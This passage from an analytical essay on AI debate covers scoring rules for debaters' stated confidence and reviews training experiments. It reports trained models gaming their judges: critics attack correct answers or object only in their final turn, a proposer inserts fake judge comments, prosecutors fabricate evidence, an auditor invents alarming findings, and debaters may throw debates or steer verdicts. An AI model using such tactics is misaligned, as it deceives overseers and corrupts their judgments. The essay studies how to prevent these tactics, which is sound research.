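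If the judge can see a debater's confidence report, the report can directly change the verdict. A judge who reads that a debater is 90% confident may find its case more convincing, or may distrust it for boasting. Let w(r) be the debater's chance of winning if it reports r. Oesterheld and colleagues call a report honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that w(r) = r, so the report is still accurate after people have reacted to it. A report of 80% that leads to a 65% chance of winning is not a fixed point, so people can't rely on it.

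There may be several fixed points. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate, because readers would respond to it in a way that makes it true.

The report with the highest expected score is usually not a fixed point, where stated confidence equals the resulting chance of winning, even when there is only one such point. Suppose a debater that reports confidence r wins with probability w(r) = 0.49 + 0.3r, so every 10 points of stated confidence add 3 points to its chance of winning. The only honest report is 70%, which has an expected Brier reward of −0.210. The expected reward is highest, at −0.201, when the debater reports 85%, which overstates its resulting 74.5% chance of winning by 10.5 points.

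Exaggerating makes a debater's report less accurate, but the penalty is the square of the error, so the first few points of exaggeration add almost nothing to it. Each point also makes the verdict a little more predictable, and at first this benefit is larger than the added penalty. Some exaggeration therefore raises the debater's expected score unless the honest report is 50% or the judge ignores the report. If the honest report is below 50%, the debater gains by reporting a number that is too low.

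At the best report, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, the error is

r − w(r) = w′(r) × G′(r) / G″(r)

where w′ is the judge's sensitivity to the report, G′ is the slope of G and G″ is its curvature. For the Brier score, the right-hand side is w′(r) × (r − 0.5), which gives 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 in the example. The error is never more than half the judge's greatest sensitivity, so with a sensitivity of 0.3 it is at most 15 points.

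Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar bounds for more than two outcomes. They also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes and found an average distance of 0.10 between the reported and actual probabilities. In a quarter of cases, this error was above 0.138. Because the cases were artificial, they show that sizeable errors are possible, but not how strongly real judges respond to stated confidence.

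Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers a case in which confident forecasts make the predicted outcome less likely, as when voters stay home because their candidate seems sure to win. Extreme reports then push the outcome's probability towards 50%, and forecasters score best by reporting something less extreme than the truth. A designer who doesn't know whether the judge trusts or distrusts confident debaters therefore can't correct the distortion by lowering every report.

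Chan proposes audits whose expected penalty grows as the report moves away from the true probability. Suppose the expected penalty in the earlier example is the squared distance from 70%. The debater's best report then falls from 85% to 74.3%, and a penalty five times as large lowers it to 71.1%. No finite penalty makes 70% the best report while the Brier score still rewards a predictable verdict, so Chan proposes replacing the scoring rule with a flat payment and keeping the audit. But the auditor must be able to recognise an inaccurate report, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithmic system.

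Adding a win reward makes exaggeration worse, because the debater also gains from the extra wins. If the debater in the example receives the sum of a win reward and a Brier score, it does best by reporting 100%, which gives it a 79% chance of winning. So if the judge can see the reports, the reward that stops debaters from losing on purpose also makes their reports uninformative.

The debater would still face this temptation if its report were scored against a known answer, because it would still want to influence the verdict. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyses a similar conflict of interest. A mayor asks for a weather forecast before choosing a park or a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster has ties to the hall's owner. Boutilier proves that the mayor can restore honest reporting by subtracting the forecaster's benefit from the payment.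 In a debate, the benefit is the win reward, so subtracting it would also remove the reason to argue.

The conflict is manageable when the stake is small. Under the Brier score, a debater that can gain at most δ by influencing the judge will misreport its confidence by at most the square root of δ. If δ is 0.04, the report can be off by up to 20 percentage points, and if δ is 0.01, by up to 10. The incentive to misreport is strongest near the point where the decision changes. In Boutilier's setting this limits the harm, because a decision-maker near that point is almost indifferent between the options.

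### Changing the scoring rule

Based on the error formula, a designer should be able to make visible reports more accurate by choosing a scoring rule whose curvature is large compared with its slope. Misreporting then lowers a debater's score a lot, while influencing the outcome raises it only a little. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for questions with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the judge's sensitivity can make the error as small as desired.

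The proposed solution uses a slope that grows exponentially, such as G′(r) = exp(Kr), where K is a number the designer chooses. The curvature is then K times the slope, so the error is at most the judge's sensitivity divided by K. With a sensitivity of 0.3 and K = 15, the error is at most 2 percentage points.

But with K = 15, the penalty for a small misreport near 90% is about 160,000 times the penalty for the same misreport near 10%. Training would teach the debater to report high probabilities accurately but would teach it almost nothing about reporting low ones. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a comparably strong guarantee also has very uneven penalties.

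The exponential rule also prevents throwing the debate, because its slope is always positive. But it gives a debater with an 80% chance of winning about 8,000 times as much incentive to improve its case as one with a 20% chance, so the likely loser would have almost no incentive to argue.

This repair is unavailable with three or more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some error must remain under any proper scoring rule, and that it grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small. The possible reports on three outcomes can be drawn as points in a triangle, with contour lines joining reports that have the same value of G. To keep the error small, G must curve sharply in every direction, including along the contour lines. The contours then have to bend into loops about as small as the permitted error, and loops that small cannot fill the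 triangle. With two outcomes, the reports lie along a single line, so the problem does not arise. A debate between two answers therefore avoids the problem unless it can end in a draw, which adds a third outcome.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest asking forecasters what will happen under each possible response to their forecast. If policymakers impose social distancing whenever someone forecasts many Covid cases, and distancing prevents the cases, no single forecast can be right. A forecaster can still correctly predict what will happen with distancing and what will happen without it. In a debate, a judge might use the debaters' stated confidence only to decide which of two disputed claims to examine. Each debater could then forecast its chance of winning for each claim the judge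 might examine, and neither forecast would change the chance it describes.

The debater may still lie to steer the judge towards the more predictable claim. Suppose it has a 50% chance of winning if the judge examines the first claim and a 25% chance if the judge examines the second, and the judge examines whichever has the higher forecast. If the debater forecasts honestly, the judge examines the first claim and the expected Brier reward is −0.25. If the debater falsely forecasts 20% for the first claim, the judge examines the second instead and never tests the false forecast, and the expected reward rises to −0.19. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this kind of manipulation in general. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes preventing it through zero-sum competition between forecasters.

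Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the part of the score that rewards predictable outcomes. If a debater reports confidence r and wins with probability p, the expected Brier penalty is (r − p)², for the error in the report, plus p(1 − p), for the uncertainty of the outcome. An accurate debater gains from deliberately losing only because of the second term. If the designer subtracts that term, an accurate report has an expected penalty of zero whatever p is. With a win reward of 1 added, a slightly better argument then raises either side's expected score by as much as it raises that side's chance of winning.

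The designer does not know p, but can estimate the uncertainty by repeating the debate after the same report. If the debater wins a share s of n debates, the corrected penalty is

(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

Suppose the debater reports 20% and wins two of eight debates. The first term is 0.0025 and the second is about 0.0268, so the penalty is −0.024, which is a small bonus. The correction is right on average and works with as few as two debates, although single estimates are noisy.

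Asking the judge to vote several times on one transcript would take less compute, but this works only for reports made after the last speech. If the debater reported earlier, repeated votes do not capture how much the verdict would vary between debates, and the debater could still gain by making the debate more predictable. GRPO already samples many responses to the same question, but the designer could use them for this correction only if they all shared the same report.

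### Keeping the report from the judge

Hiding the report from the judge until after the verdict is simpler. The report then cannot sway the judge, so a debater rewarded with the sum of a win reward and a Brier score does best by reporting its actual chance of winning. The supervisor can still read the report later, but the judge has to decide without information that might have helped. The scoring rule also does nothing to discourage a debater from sounding confident in its speeches.

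Hiding the report does not stop a debater from making its own forecast come true. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) describes a worker who predicts whether she will take a photograph during the day or at night. On cloudy days she has no preference and plans to toss a coin, so she forecasts an 80% chance of working in the daytime. But under the scoring rule, that forecast scores 4.85 if she works in the daytime and 1.21 if she works at night. This makes her prefer the daytime on cloudy days, which raises the probability to 90%, so she should have forecast 90%.

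Oka and colleagues prove that only a strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that a worker's best forecast of her own behaviour matches what she will do. The forecast is honest, but the reward has changed her behaviour. Likewise, a debater under a pure Brier reward could honestly report a 5% chance of winning, sealed before the debate, and then argue badly enough to make that report accurate.

A sealed report also weakens the incentive to use arguments discovered during the debate. Suppose a debater has reported a 20% chance of winning and then finds an argument that would raise its chance to 80%. Under a pure Brier reward, using the argument lowers its expected reward by 0.36. Under the sum of the win and Brier rewards with λ = 1, using it raises the expected reward by 0.24. If the debater reported after its last speech instead, the gain would be 0.60, the same as under a win reward alone.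 A late, hidden report therefore better preserves the incentive to use new arguments, although by then the debater has spent longer persuading itself.

When the judge needs to see the reports, the designer could still hide them in a random subset of debates and train the debaters only on those. This resembles earlier proposals, mentioned by Oesterheld and colleagues, to have an AI system predict what would happen in a world that its prediction cannot influence. The debater must not know in advance whether the judge will see its report. Both the win reward and the accuracy score must come from the debates with hidden reports, since a win reward in the others would bring back the incentive to exaggerate. The resulting reports forecast what a judge would decide without seeing them, so they may be less accurate for judges who do.

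Keeping the judge's decision rule secret is a weaker measure. Boutilier points out that an expert who is unsure how a decision-maker will use a forecast has less reason to misreport, but may still guess well enough to benefit from misreporting. Debaters trained on thousands of verdicts would probably learn how the judge responds to their reports.

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe training methods that lead to honest reports even when the reports are visible. The designer collects verdicts produced by the debater's current reports, trains the debater to predict those verdicts as if they were fixed, then repeats the process with new verdicts. In the earlier example, a debater that starts by reporting 50% wins 64% of the time, so it learns to report 64%. It then wins 68.2% of the time, and further rounds bring its report to the honest 70%. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead tries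 different reports and reinforces those that score best, including those that score well because they influenced the judge.

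## What paying for wins has produced in trained debaters

A debater scored only on how well it predicts the verdict may have no incentive to argue well. How much a supervisor would lose by dropping the win reward depends on what that reward has produced. It has made some debaters more informative but taught others to exploit the judge, sometimes in the same training run that improved their answers.

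### Self-play on reading comprehension

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters. Another researcher had tried in 2023 and found no significant improvement. They trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, to argue for assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, could not read the stories and relied on what the debaters said and quoted.

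The model trained through self-play, debating copies of itself. At each of one side's turns, the experimenters sampled two speeches, continued the debate from each, and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The reward for winning was therefore graded by the judge's confidence. Debaters trained on the logarithm of that confidence were slightly weaker, winning 41% of their debates against models trained on the confidence itself.

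Over training, the model's win rate against its other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The debaters never saw which answers were correct. Models trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent also became more convincing, but they did not make the judge more accurate. The fully trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start, while the unopposed models mostly repeated their earlier quotes. The debaters' skill also transferred better than the unopposed models' skill to a judge they had not trained against.

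Catching the opponent's errors added little to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading one speaker for each answer when neither had seen the other's case, and 68% after reading a single speaker. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as two-round debates. Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing good evidence for both answers, though the win reward gave debaters their reason to look for that evidence.

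### Critics that attack correct answers

In these reading debates, the experimenters assigned both answers. Debate training can also improve the answers themselves if one debater, the proposer, writes its own solution and another, the critic, responds to it. (The proposer has the same role as the generator in the Google DeepMind run.)

One set of training runs in 2026 used this format on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, played both proposer and critic, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged. In the short version, the critic responded once. In the long version, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal and the critic replied to it. For comparison, the experimenters trained one proposer to win the judge's approval without an opponent and another on the known answers.

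The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. Both versions of debate ended ahead of the proposer with no opponent and behind the one trained on known answers. This is weak evidence, because the experimenters used one random seed and had put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. When Qwen also served as the judge, the four methods did about equally well. That judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

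The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found an error. In the long version, it learned to agree with the proposer at first, then declare the solution wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. After the first 50 training steps, the Llama judge's verdicts matched the truth much less often, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

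The proposer was able to keep improving as the judge got worse because the algorithm compared eight attempts at each question and only their relative rewards mattered. For example, harsh critiques might cut the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 40% for correct solutions and from 50% to 10% for wrong ones. The judge would then reject most correct solutions, but a correct one would still earn 0.3 more than a wrong one on average, down from 0.4, and the proposer could learn from that difference.

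The experimenters blamed the game for always rewarding the critic when it persuaded the judge that the solution was wrong, never rewarding it for honesty, and letting it speak last. Carro and colleagues likewise found that turn-taking debates favour the second speaker. The suggested fixes were a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is unfounded, and final statements that both sides write simultaneously. It is unclear whether these would solve the problem or lead the critic to a subtler trick. The penalty also requires someone to recognise an unfounded critique, which this judge had failed to do.

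Kenton and colleagues got better results with more capable models and harder problems. They say the Qwen model could already solve most of MATH, and think this is why the other experimenters had to limit how long it could reason. In their run, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when it was trained on known answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between having no critic and training on known answers.

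The more important difference was that, later in training, accuracy without a critic fell from its peak. The proposer learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic, and did this in about 90% of its responses by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the proposer did not develop this behaviour and accuracy stayed near its peak. Stable accuracy matters on questions without known answers, because the supervisor cannot tell when to stop training.

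These benefits depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote at length, won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Even with the limit, the critic conceded often early in training but rarely later. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. Letting the proposer rebut the critic partly made up for the weaker judge. Using several judges might also help, but according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, few experiments have tried this.

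In a separate account of the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who may argue dishonestly without that meaning the system has failed. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. If only that answer will be used, the critic's honesty matters only through its effect on the proposer, and scoring the critic's confidence might add little. That scoring matters more if a supervisor also wants to read the debates.

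Rewards for finding fault cause similar problems outside debate. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for concerning behaviour. When the reward depended on how concerning the findings were, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. Comparing pairs of investigations made the reward more robust, but the auditor still needed to practise on harmless models to keep its false alarms low. Debate training could similarly include solutions known to be correct and reward critics for not finding fault with them, but this again requires some known answers.

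### A critic that may agree

In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, the critic decides whether it agrees with the proposer before it speaks. The tests measure only whether a critic helps a weaker judge tell correct answers from wrong ones. They initially used programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and later tests added mathematics.

The table shows the judge's macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives equal weight to identifying correct answers and identifying wrong ones. In the second column of scores, the proposer defends its answer unopposed.

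| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Answer and defence | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
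| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Debate clearly beat an unopposed defence for both pairs of models tested on the puzzles, and for the larger Qwen pair on programming and mathematics. The programming gain fell from 14 points to 7 when the judge had a simpler prompt. The gpt-oss pair also gained on mathematics, but only because the unopposed defence had misled the judge, which did just as well with the answer alone as with a debate.

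Rebuttals rarely changed the judge's verdict. In the three programming and puzzle pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate 94–99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals might still be useful in training, which they did not test.

On those pairings, the critic reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7–10 points, and the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. The trained critic in the MATH runs, however, made the judge reject more correct answers. Unlike the first critic, it was trained to win and could gain only from a rejection, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference caused the extra rejections.

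According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at classifying answers and the judge checks what the critic says. The gpt-oss judge checked less when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed on programming problems, the judge had worked through the answer itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one.

Judges also tended to follow critics that were wrong. The larger Qwen pair's judge was right 88% of the time when the critic was right and 47% of the time when the critic was wrong. Some of this difference is because critics make mistakes on harder questions. Still, a critic trained to win could easily exploit a judge that relies this much on an honest critic.

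One objection is that this is no longer adversarial debate. A critic that gives its sincere opinion works more like a grading aid, but a method for supervising powerful models has to work when debaters are trying to win. Elasky and colleagues themselves describe their critic as closer to a verifier than an advocate. The reply is that the format tests a collaborative game on its own terms, and that the next step is to train models under both collaborative and zero-sum rewards.

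On the five pairings where debate beat an unopposed defence on macro-F1, balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong answers, also rose by 6–14 points. Macro-F1 penalises judges that lean heavily towards one verdict, and judges who hear only the proposer's defence tend to accept. Some of debate's macro-F1 advantage could therefore reflect more evenly split verdicts instead of better ones, but guessing more evenly cannot raise balanced accuracy.

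The proposed training reward has a winner and a loser only when the debaters disagree. If they agree, both get nothing when the answer is right and both lose when it is wrong. This lets the critic accept a good solution without being punished, but it does not make the critic's stance fully honest. Suppose a win scores 1, and losing or agreeing on a wrong answer scores −1. A critic that gives the solution a 60% chance of being correct expects −0.4 if it agrees and −0.2 if it disagrees. It should therefore dispute a solution it thinks is probably right, and agree only when it is more than two-thirds sure.

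The proposer's incentives are also slightly flawed. A correct solution earns it 1 if the critic wrongly objects and 0 if the critic agrees, so it gains by making correct work look suspicious, provided the judge still accepts it. And if the judge decides which answers count as wrong, the critic should agree whenever it expects the judge to accept the solution, even if it thinks the solution is wrong. The critic's choice to agree or object is then in effect a confidence report with only two possible values, scored against the judge's verdict.

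### Trained and untrained critics

If an untrained critic helps as much as a trained one, removing the critic's reward for winning would do little harm. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without training any models. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. It simulated a better-trained proposer by choosing the solution the judge rated highest out of several, and a better-trained critic by choosing the critique that most lowered the judge's rating of a solution.

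On programming questions without a critic, stronger selection made the solutions shown to the judge more convincing but less often correct. Adding an ordinary critic largely fixed this. Neither choosing the most damaging of ten critiques nor choosing the best rebuttals detectably changed the proposer's accuracy.

The main experiment covered only 28 questions, and its estimates became noisier as selection became stronger, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The debaters also had no private reasoning, so an untrained critic often raised several false objections before reaching a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

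Preliminary training runs led Kenton and colleagues to the opposite conclusion. Critics that stayed fixed while the proposer trained did no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. They take this to show that the two must train together. The two findings may be compatible, because a proposer in training can learn over many questions what a fixed critic tends to miss, while choosing the best of several solutions to one question involves no such learning.

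However, training critics as opponents may not be the best approach. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves, in a formal model of learning, that opposing debaters can be worse for learning than cooperating ones. It also finds that small errors in the feedback can disproportionately damage what is learned. The second result is a reason for caution about any reward based on a fallible judge's verdict, whether the reward is for winning or for accurate confidence.

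### Persuasion and truthfulness

The clearest evidence that rewarding persuasion can make models less truthful comes from an experiment in which the model had no opponent. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. An AI juror stated its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges, and the prosecutor's reward was mainly the rise in that probability. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so another model could identify claims the prosecutor had made up.

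Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model moved a juror who began at 10% up by an average of 49 points. After training, the average was 86 points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication also increased in two settings where the models had not been trained, selling houses and giving nutrition advice. Honest methods such as logical argument were also persuasive, but the reward did not favor them over fabrication.

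Telling the prosecutor which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded during training. Penalising the prosecutor for each bad tactic cut the number it used by more than half, but its persuasiveness then improved much less. The penalty required another model to spot the bad tactics, which is easier with a complete list of evidence than in an open-ended debate.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary evidence. The experiment left the model's weights unchanged and evolved the written instructions that told debaters how to argue. One version kept the instructions that won the most debates, and the other kept pairs of instructions that together helped the judge find the right answer. On new questions, the instructions selected for winning led judges to the right answer at least as often, with a smaller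 drop in accuracy from the training questions.

The truth-seeking version probably overfitted, since some training sets contained as few as three questions. Rewarding wins did not always favour honest styles. In one run, instructions based on rational argument led for most of the experiment, but instructions based on deception overtook them in the last two generations. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding correct verdicts is not automatically a better way to get them than rewarding wins.

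Opposition may explain much of the difference between these results. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters and the debaters using Reedi and colleagues' instructions faced rivals who could present the other side, and judges did well. The prosecutors and the unopposed speakers had no rival, and their persuasiveness did not help anyone find the truth. A critic that speaks last is in a similar position to the prosecutors, since nobody can answer its final speech.

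### Consequences for a confidence reward

No published experiment appears to have trained opposing debaters solely on how well their stated confidence predicts the verdict. The closest is by Zhu and colleagues, whose debaters cooperated and were rewarded based on known answers. The prediction that debaters would throw debates under such a reward therefore still rests on calculation alone, and trained debaters may behave differently. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) studied a related game in which one model argues and another assigns probabilities. They found that trained agents settled into degenerate strategies instead of the ones the theory predicted.

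In a proposer–critic debate, the case for a win reward is stronger for the proposer than for the critic. The proposer's accuracy improved in these runs because correct solutions won more votes, and a proposer scored only on its forecast could do better by losing on purpose. The critic's win reward produced the unfounded attacks, and the evidence that critics need training is mixed.

But scoring the critic's confidence against the verdict would not stop those attacks. Suppose a critic can get the judge to reject a correct solution 95% of the time. If it attacks and reports 95%, its Brier reward averages about −0.05. If it concedes and reports 0%, its reward is 0, assuming the judge then always accepts the solution. This tiny incentive to concede disappears as the attacks become more reliable. Adding a reward of 1 for winning raises the expected reward for attacking to 0.90, while conceding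 still gets 0.

Scoring the critic against known answers looks more promising, and Kenton and colleagues have some direct evidence. They trained a critic on solutions from a fixed proposer, using two rewards based on known answers. When rewarded for correctly saying whether the solution was right, the critic learned to do so reasonably well. When rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change. The critic could evidently learn to recognise good solutions, even though in the main runs it learned to attack them. A separate confidence report might give a supervisor access to that knowledge. But the critic was rewarded for a yes-or-no assessment, so the experiment does not show that a critic can give calibrated probabilities while also trying to win.

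Training a debater to persuade might also damage the judgement that its stated confidence is supposed to express. Wei and colleagues asked their prosecutor models whether claims the models had made up earlier were true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising these fabrications, and they did worse still when asked in the middle of a trial. Adding a second training objective for spotting fabrications made them almost perfect at it, but they used bad tactics about as often as before. If confidence rewards work the same way, a debater could learn to report accurately that its case is weak and still mislead the judge in its speeches.

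## Scoring two debaters against each other

A debater rewarded only for forecasting the verdict may gain by losing on purpose, while one rewarded for winning may learn to exploit the judge. A third option, relative scoring, makes the debaters compete on accuracy by giving each its own score minus its opponent's. Kilgour and Gerchak proposed such payments for human forecasters in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). With more than two forecasters, their rule subtracts the average score of the others.

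### How the comparison works

The two reports must refer to the same claim. If A defends a claim and B attacks it, and B gives itself a 10% chance of winning, then B is giving the claim a 90% chance of acceptance. Write a and b for the chances of acceptance that A and B report, and p for the true chance. Under the Brier score, A's expected relative reward is

(b − p)² − (a − p)²

and B's is the same number with the opposite sign. If the true chance is 0.7, A reports 0.7 and B reports 0.9, their separate scores average −0.21 and −0.25. Relative scoring therefore gives A an expected +0.04 and B −0.04.

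If B cannot see A's report, A's report has no effect on B's score, so A still does best by reporting what it believes. Under relative scoring, unlike separate scoring, the penalty for an unpredictable verdict, p(1 − p), cancels because it appears in both debaters' scores. Two accurate debaters therefore each have an expected score of 0 however predictable the verdict is, so neither gains by conceding to make it more predictable. Boeken and colleagues remove the same penalty by repeating the debate, but relative scoring makes the repetition unnecessary.

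### Hudson's theorem

Hudson proves that relative scoring can also stop forecasters from steering a decision. In one of his examples, a patient has a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. Doctors ask for both probabilities and choose the treatment with the lower predicted risk. A single forecaster can gain by lying about the less predictable option, as in the earlier example of a judge choosing which claim to examine. If the forecaster claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the doctors choose ordinary care, and the forecaster's expected Brier reward rises from −0.16 to −0.09.

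Now suppose two forecasters are scored against each other, and the doctors believe the more hopeful forecast for each treatment. If one forecaster tells this lie and the other is honest, the doctors still see a 20% risk with extra care, so they provide it. The liar's forecast is then off by 75 percentage points, which gives an expected reward of −0.56. If both tell the lie, either one can gain 0.56 by switching to the truth.

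The general proof uses the same reasoning. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can always expect at least 0 by reporting them. Since the rewards add up to 0, everyone must expect exactly 0 in equilibrium. If one forecaster made a bad option look best, another could report the truth about it without changing the choice, and would expect more than 0. If one forecaster made the best option look worse than it is, another's honest report would get it chosen, and the honest forecaster would again expect more than 0. So in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the option they would pick if they knew the truth, and the forecasts for that option are accurate.

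Forecasts for the other options can be wrong, because nobody tests them. But they cannot be too far off, or the opponent could make the option look just good enough to be chosen and then win on accuracy. Hudson also considers a decision-maker who always picks an option on which the forecasts differ. This makes honesty strictly best for every option, but small random errors in the forecasts lead to arbitrary choices. A judge who examined whichever claim the debaters disagreed about would run a similar risk.

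Hudson also proves that relative scoring is the only rule with this property among scoring rules that treat all options, outcomes and forecasters alike. The published version of the theorem allows an additional term in a forecaster's score that depends only on the other forecasters' reports, which doesn't affect that forecaster's incentives.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a decision-maker with random preferences tended to choose the actions that looked best. Models trained on an ordinary score became the most accurate about the chosen actions, because they learned to steer the choice towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose, then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving.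 With relative scoring, accuracy rose both for the chosen actions and across all actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson retrained models that had already learned to steer. Scoring a model against an identical copy worked about as well as removing its influence over the choice. Scoring it against a slightly different version of itself reduced the steering faster and further. Using the Brier score instead of the log score changed the results little. But these models produced only probabilities, not arguments, and each competed against a version of itself with nearly the same information.

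The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose one forecaster in the hospital knows nothing and always says 50%, and the doctors average the two forecasts. Hudson shows that this rule is also safe when two forecasters are equally informed. Here, an honest expert gets the patient extra care and has an expected score of 0.3² = 0.09. If the expert instead claims a 95% risk with extra care, the average forecast is 72.5% for extra care and 70% for ordinary care. The doctors then choose ordinary care, and the expert's expected score rises to 0.4² = 0.16. The expert again has an incentive to steer the decision, this time towards whatever the opponent predicts worst.

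A similar calculation applies when the judge can see a debater's report. In the earlier example, a debater scored alone did best by reporting 85% when the honest report was 70%. If the opponent correctly reports 70% and the judge can't see that report, the exaggerating debater's expected relative score is −0.009, compared with 0 for honesty. If the opponent always says 50%, some exaggeration again scores better than honesty.

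### What the debaters would argue about

Hudson's forecasters influence the outcome only through their forecasts, whereas debaters also influence it by arguing. The formula for A's expected reward implies that, once the reports are fixed, A gains 2(a − b) for each unit increase in the chance of acceptance. B gains the same amount for each unit decrease. Each debater's incentive to argue is therefore proportional to how much they disagree.

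| A's confidence in its side | B's confidence in its side | a | b | Gain from arguing for one's own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 83% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.32 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.40 |

The first row uses the average confidence of untrained models after their closing speeches. Debaters this overconfident would have more reason to argue than under a win reward, where the gain is 1. As training made their forecasts more accurate, they would disagree less and so have less incentive to argue.

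The last row is the example from the start of this section. A defends the claim but gives it a lower chance of acceptance than B does, so A gains if the judge rejects it. If A argued badly enough to cut the chance from 0.7 to 0.6, its expected reward would double from 0.04 to 0.08. Relative scoring can therefore reward a debater for losing on purpose. It encourages each debater to argue for its assigned side only when the two debaters' confidences in their own sides add up to more than 100%.

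A designer can add a win reward with weight λ, which makes the gain λ + 2(a − b) for both debaters. A weight of 2 prevents throwing in every case, and a weight of 1 is enough unless b exceeds a by more than 0.5. The gain is the same for both debaters, so this also removes the imbalance found with separate Brier scores. But the win reward restores the incentive to mislead the judge.

### When the debaters agree

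If both debaters think there is a 0.9 probability that the judge will accept a false claim, relative scoring gives neither a reason to show that it is false. If they were rewarded for winning, the debater attacking the claim would still gain by doing so.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes a model in which this kind of agreement produces wrong answers. Two debaters know everything relevant to a question, but each can show the judge only a limited number of facts. Each answers with a number and is rewarded for how much closer that number is to the judge's final belief than the opponent's number is, so whenever the judge's belief shifts, one debater gains what the other loses.

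Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd number of four facts are true, and each debater can reveal three facts. A judge who initially thinks each fact is equally likely to be true or false stays at 50% until all four are known. A debater that gives the correct answer cannot prove it alone, and an opponent that answers 50% can keep the judge there by not revealing the fourth fact. So both debaters do best by answering 50%, even though they know the truth and could have proved it together.

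Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting some failures by reversing the speaking order. If two debaters play optimally but give different answers, the one who speaks last expects a reward equal to the distance between the answers, so a large change in reward when the order is reversed suggests that the debate is not tracking the truth. This test misses the four-fact failure because both debaters give the same wrong answer and the order makes no difference.

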